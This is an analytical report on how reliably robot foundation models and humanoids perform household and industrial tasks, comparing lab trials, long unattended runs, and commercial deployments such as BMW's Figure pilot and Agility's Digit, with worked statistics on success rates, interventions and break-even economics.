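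The company then tested its full model on 785 garments in unseen homes. The robot folded and stacked 778 of them, a success rate of 99.1%. If the trials were independent, the true rate was probably between about 98.2% and 99.6%. The clothes ranged from blouses to thick long-sleeved tops, and started in baskets or in piles on the bed. Sunday did no training in the homes and set the scoring rules beforehand. A second person reviewed each grade, and the company published every video, which lets outsiders check the scoring.

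Sunday broke down the results by garment, starting arrangement, robot position and sheet colour, but not by home. This leaves the same uncertainty as in Figure's trial, because if the hundreds of garments came from only a handful of homes, the results would be a less precise guide to performance in other homes than the narrow interval suggests. The test also excluded socks, underwear and bras, which people usually pair, sort or hang, although a real basket of laundry contains plenty of them.

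### Why one garment is easier than a whole room

Sunday's 99.1% is a success rate per garment, while Figure's 56% is a rate per trial, where one bad towel made the whole trial a failure. If the items in each chore succeed or fail independently, the success rate per item is the *k*th root of the rate for the chore, where *k* is the number of items. The table assumes 14 toys and counts the bed as four items (two pillows and two duvet corners).

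| Chore | Items | Measured success rate | Implied rate per item | Rate per item needed to finish 90% of chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 14 | 40% | 94% | 99.3% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 62% | 89% | 97.4% |
| Making a bed | 4 | 67% | 91% | 97.4% |

Picking up toys had the lowest success rate of the three chores but the highest implied success rate per item. Figure's robot was probably quite good at picking up a single toy, and it failed the chore so often because it had to pick up 13 to 15 of them. To finish the chore 90% of the time, it would need to cut its failure rate per toy from about one in 16 to one in 130.

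Figure's 94% success rate per toy also suggests a lot of progress in the two and a half years since OK-Robot's 58.5% for a single object. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tests were different. For example, OK-Robot had to find one particular object, whereas Figure's robot had to collect everything.

Figure's robot also failed more often on each item, so the number of items explains only part of the difference between the two companies. A robot that succeeded on 99.1% of items would fold four towels in a row about 96% of the time and put away 14 toys about 88% of the time. Figure's results were far lower.

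The time limit could be part of the explanation. Figure allowed three minutes per towel, while Sunday mentioned no limit in its rules for success. Sunday's robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, but a tenth of its successful folds took longer than about 3 minutes 14 seconds. Under Figure's limit, Sunday's success rate would have been at most about 89%, which happens to match the implied rate for Figure's towels. A shirt takes more folds than a towel, so this doesn't mean the two robots are equally good. Figure's limit may also have caused few of its failures, since its robot folded four towels in just over five minutes in the video.

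Figure's chores also required more kinds of skill. To tidy a living room, a humanoid has to search for the toys, walk between the furniture, keep its balance as it bends down, and detect when no toys are left. To make a bed, it has to pull the duvet from one side and then walk round to the other. Sunday's robot folded each garment on a bed from a single position, although it also had to reach into baskets on the floor. When a task has fewer ways to fail, a developer can find and correct most of them.

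Sunday concentrated on laundry, running its robots repeatedly, looking for failures and training on those cases. Because pretraining had closed the generalisation gap, improvements made on its own premises carried over to other homes. The same model is learning to vacuum, make coffee and put away toys, but Sunday has not yet tested those skills to the same standard. The 99.1% result is strong evidence that a company can make one household skill reliable in many homes, but it doesn't show how much work the next skill will take.

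Sunday argues that a robot with 60% reliability at everything may be less useful than one that does a few valuable tasks well. This seems right for most households, since somebody has to check on a robot that often fails and finish what it leaves undone. Even with a 99.1% success rate per garment, a robot would get through a basket of 20 without a failure only about 84% of the time, and the basket would take about 46 minutes.

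极客公园 reports that competitors criticised Figure's result. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive and one of the researchers behind Mobile ALOHA, replied that useful work requires generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failed trials. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, welcomed the published numbers but said they proved that Figure's imitation learning could not generalise at all. By his definition, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

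Zhao's point is hard to dispute, even though he runs a rival company. Ensslen's goes further than the evidence, because it treats every failure in a new home as a failure to generalise. Some of those 183 failures would surely have happened in a familiar home too. There may be many of these, because Helix 02 did only about as well in a place where it had trained as Helix 2.5 did in unseen homes. Running Helix 2.5 on the same chores in homes where Figure had collected its training data would test this directly. If it still succeeded only about 56% of the time, unfamiliar homes would not be its main problem.

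## Long runs on a single task

Developers can test a robot's reliability separately from its ability to handle unfamiliar jobs and places by having it repeat the same job in the same place for an hour or more. They count how many tasks it completes and how often someone has to step in. These runs are the closest laboratory measure of unsupervised work, although the developer still chooses the job, arranges the workplace and decides what counts as an intervention.

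### Why repetition is harder than single trials

Without resets, each cycle starts with the errors left over from the last one. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π\*0.6* (2025) explains that these errors can also grow, because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from its training data, where a bigger mistake is more likely.

A simple model shows how much depends on whether the robot corrects them:

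*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *c* *x*<sub>*n*</sub> + *e*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is how far a stack of towels is from its usual place at the start of cycle *n*, *e*<sub>*n*</sub> is a new random error, and *c* is the share of the old offset that the robot leaves uncorrected. Suppose the new errors are typically 1 centimetre. If the robot corrects nothing (*c* = 1), the stack will typically be about 10 centimetres out of place after 100 cycles, because the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of cycles. If it removes half the offset each time (*c* = 0.5), the typical offset levels off at about 1.2 centimetres. Two robots with the same typical error per cycle can therefore differ greatly in how long they keep working.

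The robot's own work also changes the scene. In the *Habilis-β* logistics task, for example, objects become harder to grasp as the supply bins empty.

Tommoro Robotics used two kinds of recordings to prepare its model for long runs on a single task. In the first, operators teleoperated the robot through many repetitions without stopping, so the data included the transitions between cycles. In the second, they handled objects with no set task, which produced many examples of regrasping and repositioning.

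### Help every two minutes

In the company's February 2026 test, a two-armed humanoid took an object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor. The bins started with more than 100 objects in random piles. Each model ran for an hour.

| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Interventions per hour | Tasks per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46 s | 78 | 0.2 |
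| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 54 s | 67 | 0.5 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Tommoro's | 63 | 78 s | 46 | 1.4 |
| π0.5 | Tommoro's | 79 | 95 s | 38 | 2.1 |
| Habilis-β | Tommoro's, sped up | 124 | 137 s | 26 | 4.8 |

Habilis-β completed more than six times as many tasks as π0.5 did with standard training. But Tommoro Robotics built Habilis-β, designed the test and fine-tuned the competing models. After training on the company's data, π0.5 completed 79 tasks, so more than half of the original gap came from the data rather than the model.

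Much of the rest may also come from data. Only Habilis-β learned from demonstrations that the company had sped up, mainly by compressing the movements between grasps. In simulation, Habilis-β completed about 251 tasks an hour when trained without this change, not far above the 207 of π0.5 trained on Tommoro's data. With the sped-up demonstrations, it completed 573. The mean time between interventions (MTBI) fell from 72 to 39 seconds because the robot attempted many more tasks each hour, even though its success rate rose slightly.

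The difference between 26 and 38 interventions in the real test could be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single hour. Habilis-β had a clearer lead in the share of cycles completed, 83% against 68%.

Even so, it needed help about every two minutes and 17 seconds, so nobody could have left it alone.

### A bad fold or a stoppage

In Tommoro's test, every failed cycle was an intervention, but many failures in ordinary work don't stop the robot. The startup Dyna Robotics demonstrated this in April 2025 with a 24-hour run of its DYNA-1 model. Two robot arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and placed it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that they folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the total as more than 700 and reports that nobody had to intervene.

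With 850 napkins, a 99.4% success rate means about five bad folds in a day. A bad fold costs little, because the robot can carry on with the next napkin and someone can refold the bad one later. A stoppage costs all the work that the robot would have done before help arrived. If a robot runs for an average time *M* between stoppages and then waits a time *R* for help, the share of time it spends working is:

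*M* / (*M* + *R*)

With Habilis-β's MTBI of 137 seconds and a one-minute wait for help after each stoppage, a robot would work about 70% of the time. If each wait lasted an hour, as it might at night, the robot would work less than 4% of the time. DYNA-1's 24 hours without an intervention imply an MTBI of at least eight hours, at 95% confidence. Even with an MTBI of only eight hours and hour-long waits, a robot would work about 89% of the time. For a business that wants to run robots overnight, DYNA-1's lack of stoppages therefore matters more than its 99.4% success rate.

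Dyna reported that other robot foundation models often got into states they could not recover from during long runs (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Dyna's own result is impressive for early 2025, but it comes from an internal test, and napkins from one stack vary much less than household laundry. The speed is also less impressive than it sounds, because at 850 napkins a day the robot took about 1 minute 42 seconds for each, so 60% of human speed implies that a person needs about a minute to fold one.

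### How π\*0.6 learns from its own attempts

RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for learning from practice, relies on a second network called the value function, which estimates how many time steps remain until the robot finishes the task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the procedure:

1. The developers pretrain the policy and the value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task.
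2. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
3. The developers retrain the value function on all the data for the task. Each time step costs one point and a failure costs many, so the network learns to give low values to situations that usually end badly.
4. The system uses changes in the value to label the robot's actions as "positive" or "negative".
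5. The developers retrain the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the labels included. In use, the prompt always asks for positive actions. They can then return to step 2 with the improved policy.

The label in step 4 depends on a quantity called the advantage:

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *V*<sub>*t*+50</sub> − *V*<sub>*t*</sub> − 50

Here *V* is minus the expected number of remaining steps, and 50 steps last one second. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and a second later it predicts 900. The advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps of progress in 50 steps. If the robot instead knocks over the cup and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the developers usually set so that about 40% of the practice data qualifies. Experts' corrections always get a positive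 label.

A value function helps the policy learn which action caused a failure. If a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle with the coffee basket) at a bad angle, it may have trouble inserting the portafilter several seconds later. A good value function's estimate will already have dropped at the grasp, so the policy can learn to change the grasp rather than the insertion.

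Experts can correct the robot to show it how to recover from a serious mistake, but corrections alone would not be enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's movement, and even skilled operators can do little to improve subtle things such as overall speed, which the robot has to improve through practice.

### What practice achieved

The company tested the method on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and for the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was about 90% or higher on everything except the button-up shirt.

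The amount of practice varied. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly took two rounds of 960 attempts, with corrections in 360 attempts per round. Its throughput fell after the first round but reached double its original level after the second. In a separate experiment, two rounds of 600 attempts largely removed one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The final policy met the strict standard 97% of the time when it started from a position in which the earlier policy had often failed.

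The longest run was 13 hours of making espresso, according to Amin and colleagues. Physical Intelligence's blog post puts the run from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, but those 18 hours may include breaks. The robot also folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory, both without interruption.

These runs suggest that the policies seldom got stuck, but not that every drink was good. At a 90% success rate, a robot that attempted 100 espressos would spoil about ten. The company reported how long the espresso run lasted, but not how many drinks the robot made or spoiled.

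The robot could work on its own partly because people had done a lot of work beforehand, resetting scenes, labelling attempts and correcting mistakes. The 1,920 practice attempts at box assembly would have taken 320 hours of robot time if each had lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the tests.

### Throughput without the resets

*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to train π0.5 through practice and human corrections. The robot packed smartphones into containers at a rate of 92.5 an hour and succeeded in 80% of 60 trials. This was not a continuous run, because a person reset the scene between attempts, and the throughput excludes reset and set-up time. At that rate, each phone takes about 39 seconds, so if each reset took 30 seconds, the robot would pack at most about 52 phones an hour.

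The throughput figure also barely reflects failures. A policy trained by a simpler method scored 86.1 phones an hour although it succeeded in only 43% of trials, which makes sense if the figure mostly measures how quickly the robot works when it succeeds. The researchers say they treated every method the same way, so the figures are still useful for comparing speed within the study. But they can't be compared with Habilis-β's 124 tasks per hour of clock time.

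The study's data on human control are more informative about supervision. On another task, packing a phone's case, manual, cable and plug, people controlled the robot for 81% of the recorded time in the first round of practice and 6% in the last. The success rate rose from 10% to 95%. Practice can evidently greatly reduce the need for help, but 6% would still be more than three minutes of teleoperation per hour.

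On the same task, Yang and colleagues found that RECAP succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 80% for an older method called AWR. In Physical Intelligence's experiments on folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP had achieved much higher throughput than AWR. The tasks and models differed, and the gap of 10 percentage points could be due to chance. But each team found that its own method worked best, so a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing.

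### GEN-1's unbroken streaks

By April 2026, Generalist was reporting 99% success rates on several repetitive tasks with the model introduced in *GEN-1*. The company pretrained the model on more than half a million hours of people's activities, recorded with wearable devices, and used no robot data at this stage. It then adapted the model to each task with about an hour of robot data.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (predecessor) | GEN-1 | Repetitions in a row |
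|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | over 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | over 100 |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% | |

GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 1,800 blocks and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. Generalist did not publish success rates for those three tasks, or the number of trials behind the 99% figures.

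The streaks only partly make up for this. If the true success rate is 99%, the chance that the next 200 attempts all succeed is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. A robot would need about 650 attempts on average to produce its first streak of that length, so a developer could film one by running the robot long enough. The block run is harder to explain this way, because at 99% the chance of 1,800 successes in a row is about one in 70 million. Either the robot is far more reliable with blocks, or the run includes errors that the robot corrected or that did not stop it. Generalist describes the run as "without intervention", which is consistent with either explanation.

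Some of these streaks may also have been short. At GEN-1's best time of 15.5 seconds per phone, packing 100 phones takes about 26 minutes. It folded its fastest box in 12.1 seconds, not counting the time to fetch the cardboard or put the box away.

The improvement over GEN-0 probably has several causes, since Generalist changed the pretraining, added learning from experience and altered how the model runs. Part of the improvement seems to come from better recovery when something goes wrong. When a washer slipped in the gripper, for example, the robot might put it down and grasp it again, or use its other hand. Generalist acknowledges that such improvisation can also lead a robot to do something its user does not want.

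### Eight days of parcel sorting

In 2025, Figure posted an hour of uncut video of parcel sorting. In May 2026, it livestreamed humanoids running Helix 02 sorting small parcels at its San Jose headquarters (Humanoid Guide, *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*). The company had planned to run them for eight hours (Jungco, 2026, *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*). The stream passed 200 hours, and the robots had sorted about 249,560 parcels by the company's count (Noqta, 2026, *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting*).

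The pace hardly changed. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) gives totals of 88,000 parcels after 72 hours and 101,391 after 81. These totals and the later one work out to between about 1,220 and 1,250 parcels an hour, or one roughly every 2.9 seconds, compared with an average of about three seconds for a human sorter. The steady rate is good evidence that errors were not accumulating over the week.

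However, a fleet of robots sustained the run, not a single robot. When a robot detected a problem, it walked off for maintenance and another took its place, according to Particle News' *Figure AI Pushes Humanoid Robots to 40+ Hours in Livestreamed Warehouse Test*. Particle News' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run* reports that the system could also reset itself when the policy got stuck. Neither event counts as an intervention if the work continues without human help. Swapping robots is a sensible way to run a warehouse, but a customer with only one robot would have had stoppages. If the fleet needed no help for 200 hours, its MTBI was probably at least about 67 hours, but that figure doesn't measure how often a single robot needs repair.

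Adcock said the robots had sorted more than 30,000 parcels in the first day with "zero failures". Outside experts noted pauses and occasional errors, according to Goargula AI News (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider. Both accounts could be right if Adcock meant that the work never stopped. Errors would still matter in a warehouse, since mishandling 1% of the parcels would affect about 2,500 over the whole stream. One of the experts, Ohio State's engineering dean Ayanna Howard, said the robots were still far from being fully autonomous logistics workers.

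### From one task to the next

These runs are strong evidence that developers can make a robot work for hours on one job they have set up and trained it for. None of the runs tested whether the robot could do another job as reliably, so they are much weaker evidence of that.

Some of the same studies suggest that a high success rate on one task doesn't reliably carry over to other objects or tasks. In *ALOE*, the best policy emptied bins of familiar objects onto a conveyor in 87% of trials, but in only 69% when the objects had new shapes and colours. Another policy's success rate fell from 80% to 39%. With the same robot and training method, π\*0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time on T-shirts and shorts, but less often on button-up shirts. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it attempted, and that some jobs would need a rate above 99%.

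Developers can get around this by training the robot separately for each new task, so the amount of training each task needs is important. Tommoro Robotics recorded about ten hours of repeated demonstrations for its conveyor job, and Physical Intelligence's robot practised assembling boxes 1,920 times. If GEN-1's one hour of robot data per task proves typical, it would be practical for a factory to train a robot for each job on its line. Household work is more demanding because a robot has to switch between many chores, often with objects that nobody has arranged beforehand.

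## Records from factories, warehouses and laundries

Once a customer puts a robot to work, the developer no longer controls every condition. Parts arrive when the production line needs them, and stoppages cost money. Records of this work are only observational evidence, because nobody assigns robots to jobs at random. Customers tend to start with the jobs that suit robots best, and companies have little reason to publicise failed pilots.

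A total such as "100,000 totes moved" is hard to interpret without the hours worked, the number of robots, the changes to the site and the amount of human help. Loki Robotics, for example, says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and at corporate sites for more than six months. But Rivière and Denain report that the company also says people had to teleoperate the robots in many unusual situations.

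### Figure 02 at BMW

In 2025, Figure's second-generation humanoid, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Over ten months, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the same totals. Confirmation from a customer makes these totals more credible than most figures in this field, although BMW also has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

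The robot worked fewer hours than "ten months" suggests. BMW Group describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would total more than 2,100 hours over ten months. The reported 1,250 hours equal 125 shifts, or about six months of working days if one robot worked at a time. Figure also mentions "six months of daily runtime", so testing and preparation probably took up the rest of the ten months. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says two robots took part, but neither company has explained how the robots divided the hours.

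The totals work out to 72 parts an hour. Each loading cycle used three parts, so the robots completed a cycle about every 150 seconds on average, while the required cycle time was 84 seconds. Output was about 56% of what an uninterrupted run at the required speed would have produced. The robots weren't necessarily too slow, because the operating hours may include time spent waiting for the rest of the line.

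Figure's reliability targets were for the robot to place all three parts correctly, to within 5 millimetres, in more than 99% of cycles, and to need no interventions during a shift. The company did not publish either result, although it mentions "every intervention logged" among the things that shaped its next robot. At 240 cycles a shift, even a 99% success rate would mean two or three faulty loads a day. BMW wrote that Figure 02 worked "reliably and with absolute precision", but nobody can calculate its mean time between interventions (MTBI) without the number of interventions.

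BMW started in an easy place, a body shop that was already highly automated, where staff were used to new machines and automated carts delivered almost all the material. The pilot still led to more safety barriers and partitions and better 5G coverage in the hall, and BMW had to involve its IT, safety, production and logistics staff early. The move from the laboratory to the production line went faster than BMW expected, which is encouraging for other factories with similar jobs.

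The forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot, Figure 03. A few dozen laboratory trials would probably not have revealed this weakness. In its account of the pilot, Figure mentions locomotion, hand-eye coordination and calibration tools but not Helix, so the pilot is better evidence about humanoid hardware than about robot foundation models.

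BMW will next use Figure 03 to pick unsorted components out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. BMW also planned to start a pilot in Leipzig in summer 2026 with AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics. These announcements describe plans and early tests, and don't report operating hours or output.

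### Digit's totes and Agility's revenue

Agility's humanoid, Digit, has a longer commercial record. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and places them on conveyors. GXO began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Fortune (2024) reported Agility's chief executive as saying that the work was bringing in monthly revenue by that July.

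On 20 November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (*The Latest From Agility*). New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates the start of the count to June 2024. That averages about 270 totes per working day for the whole GXO site, or 34 an hour over an eight-hour shift. Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). If three robots had worked full shifts throughout, each would have moved only about 11 totes an hour.

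Digit's actual working pace may have been much faster, because there may have been fewer robots at first or shorter shifts. Neither company has published Digit's working hours. GXO still gave the figure as 100,000 eleven months later, in October 2026, so the total can't be used to work out how much Digit did in 2026.

Agility also reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If each error affected one tote, the robot would mishandle about 2,000 totes in 100,000. The figure also excludes any time when the robot was not on task, perhaps while waiting for help.

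Agility's accounts are a useful check, because customers usually pay for work they value. The company had to disclose its finances before it listed on the stock market on 5 November 2026. In 2025 it had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, with no robot sales.

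Even the $1.8 million overstates the demand for Digit's work. In *Agility Robotics*, written for the investment firm Dynamo, Sankar (2026) analysed the company's securities filing of 4 September 2026 and reported that robots sold outright made up 87% of 2025 sales. Nearly two-thirds of the total came from related parties, mainly one investor in the company. Income from robots that Agility owned and deployed for customers, together with training and other services, came to $213,349.

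Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for its newest robot, Digit 5. Sankar calculates that, at that price, all the services revenue would equal about 25 months of work by one robot. At the same price, the revenue from the first half of 2026 would equal three or four robots working for all six months. More were probably in use, because customers may have paid less for older robots or nothing during trials.

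Digit's reported running time is also high for this income, which suggests that much of the work was unpaid or heavily discounted. Agility says its robots have logged more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. Its services revenue for 2024 and 2025, plus all of its revenue for the first half of 2026, comes to about $632,000. Even if customers had paid all of that for those hours, the average would be less than $10 an hour, compared with about $49 an hour at $8,500 a month for a single daily shift. The comparison is rough because customers who bought their robots outright may account for some of the hours.

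Digit fleets are small. The parts supplier Schaeffler has said that three Digits work in its US plants, although Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm contracted for seven and was deploying three, according to press reports from April 2026. Nexithon Technologies calls GXO's warehouse the only customer-confirmed deployment, but Schaeffler seems to have confirmed one too. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, estimates about 75 Digits worldwide, with a range of 40 to 150.

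### How fast a rented robot has to work

A customer who rents a robot saves money only if it replaces enough paid labour. The monthly running time needed to break even is:

*h* = *C* / (*w*(*r* − *s*))

Here *C* is the monthly price, *w* is the hourly cost of a worker, *r* is the robot's throughput as a share of a person's, and *s* is the share of each running hour that a worker spends helping the robot.

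Sankar estimates that a US warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour. At $26, a Digit that works as fast as a person and needs no help breaks even at about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day. At Digit's price, a robot running 20 hours every day would need to work at least 54% as fast as a person to break even, or 64% if it also needed six minutes of help an hour. Rivière and Denain argue that slowness is not the main obstacle to deployment, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but most robots in their survey were three to ten times slower than people.

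This calculation leaves out the $25,000 deployment fee and any benefit from fewer injuries or easier staffing. According to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

Two shifts a day may also require changes to how a warehouse runs. Agility's Jonathan Hurst said that upcoming versions of Digit will be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). This implies that current versions still have to work apart from people, which takes up space and makes it harder for a worker to step in.

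### Towels and battery connectors

Dyna Robotics, whose robot arms folded napkins for 24 hours in an internal test, has also done paid work for Monster Laundry. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels there for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels passed the quality check. That is about 2,200 towels a day, which at the pace of the napkin test would have taken two or three robots running day and night, or about eight working one shift. Each robot's productivity cannot be calculated without knowing how many robots there were and how many hours they ran.

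A 99% acceptance rate means about 2,000 rejected towels, and the rate doesn't include stoppages. The deployment is still some of the best evidence that a robot foundation model can do useful work for customers, because it involved a large volume of commercial work. It is much weaker evidence that such a model can do household laundry.

Humanoids at the Chinese battery maker CATL do a more precise job, inserting connectors into battery packs. The company says they work at human speed and with 99% reliability. The connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes them difficult for robots to handle. In a laboratory study that Rivière and Denain cite, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with a 100% success rate but took 27 seconds for each.

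CATL's 99% success rate is harder to assess than BMW's figures because it comes without a count of insertions, robots or interventions. If a battery pack needed ten connections and each failed independently 1% of the time, about one pack in ten would have at least one fault and need rework. A factory can tolerate this if it tests every connection and has a worker correct the failures before the pack moves on.

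### Why Vulcan and Stretch are more reliable

The most credible claims of reliability above 99% concern warehouse robots that pick up and move objects. Amazon's Vulcan is a stationary arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and fragile things such as a bag of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch moves heavy cardboard boxes from containers to conveyors and appears faster than a person. Its customers include the clothing company Gap.

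Rivière and Denain estimate that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists rather than published logs. The systems' continued use in warehouses supports this estimate, because operators would notice frequent failures. At 6,000 items a day, 99% reliability would mean about 60 errors a day, and 99.9% about six.

Several features make these jobs easier than most household chores. An item only has to reach the right compartment or conveyor, so a box that lands a few centimetres to one side is usually fine. Each move is nearly a complete task, so errors don't accumulate over a long series of steps. Vulcan's pods and compartments are always within reach, and no people work in its area. An employee moves Stretch to each job, so it doesn't have to find its own way there.

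Vulcan can also call a person when it can't handle an item, which improves its success rate on the items it attempts. Suppose a robot receives 300 items an hour, passes 2% to a worker and succeeds with 99.9% of the rest. It makes a mistake about once every three and a half hours, but a worker still has to handle six items an hour. If the robot can set these aside, one person can clear them at the end of the shift. If it has to stop and wait for help each time, its MTBI is ten minutes.

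Rivière and Denain write that purpose-built systems already work well on commercially deployed manipulation tasks. Their high reliability is not evidence that a general robot foundation model would do as well. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and does one kind of job. A general model would be more useful to a warehouse if it could do many other jobs about as reliably, but the commercial records so far don't show that it can.

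### Orders and trials in late 2026

Recent announcements are much larger than the work done so far.

| Companies | Planned | Already done |
|---|---|---|
| Agility and an unnamed customer | 1,000 Digit 5 robots on a three-year contract | Agility has built about ten Digit 5 robots |
| GXO and Agility | Digit 4 at two more warehouses from early 2027 | More than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch |
| GXO and Apptronik | Up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, starting in late 2027 | Tests on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's site |

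Agility values its order at more than $300 million. GeekWire reports that, in the fine print, the company says this figure "is not a measure of current period revenue" and depends on reaching certain milestones. The customer is a related party, according to Nexithon Technologies. Agility will give the customer warrants, which are rights to buy shares, as the robots go into service, so the customer has a financial reason to deploy them apart from the work they do.

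GXO's agreement with Apptronik, announced on 12 November 2026, is a letter of intent, which is a weaker commitment than a contract. GXO's decision to expand its work with Agility is more informative, because GXO has watched Digit for almost three years and still wants more of the robots. But GXO also has an agreement with a third robot maker, Reflex Robotics, which suggests it is still deciding which robot suits its warehouses best.

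Nexithon Technologies summarises factory results reported by two Chinese companies. PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. By the 3/*n* rule, the error-free run implies a true failure rate below about 0.13% under those conditions. That is excellent, but one shift is too short to show how often the robot would break down or how it would handle a change of parts.

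The other company, Aitu, makes sewing robots that succeed in separating pieces of fabric 97% of the time. More than 98% of their work meets quality standards, and the robots would pay for themselves in an estimated 18 months. If that estimate is right, robots that are well below 99.9% reliable can be worth buying, as long as failures cost little and someone is nearby to deal with them.

### Why shipments overstate useful work

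Shipment figures include every robot that leaves a factory, even those used on stage or never unpacked. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that he estimates buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a number in the low thousands are working and most of the rest went to entertainment. If "low thousands" means 2,000 to 4,000, then 10% to 20% of the installed robots are working.

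Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, estimates that China will ship about three times as many humanoid robots in 2026 as in 2025. Fang attributes about 50% of demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations.

Fang's 50% figure for factories seems to conflict with Zhou's much lower estimate of working robots. This may be partly because Fang's figures cover China in 2026, while Zhou's cover the world in 2025. Factories may also buy robots for trials that never lead to regular work. Each number is one person's estimate, so neither is enough to establish how many humanoids are productive.

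Operating hours are a better measure of deployment than shipments. Agility's 65,000 hours are about what 33 robots would log working a single shift for one year. At that rate, all 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 would have logged about 40 million hours in a year. Few companies publish their hours, so the industry's total is unknown, but Agility's is small compared with what the shipment figures might suggest.

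### Grading tasks from research to production

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. For each task, they considered the best robot of any design, including wheeled robots, drones and stationary arms.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
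| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
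| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items, inspecting things underwater |

Only one of the eleven tasks that mainly involve manipulation, picking and placing items, had moved beyond the laboratory grades. All three tasks that mainly involve navigation had reached pilots or production.

The grades depend on how broadly the task is defined. Dyna's commercial towel folding did not move laundry into the pilot grade, because the task also included T-shirts, trousers, sheets and sweaters. CATL's robots insert connectors in a factory, but the cable task requires working inside a cramped PC case, where the robot can't see well. A company that needs only the narrow version of a task may therefore be able to use a robot years before the broad version is ready.

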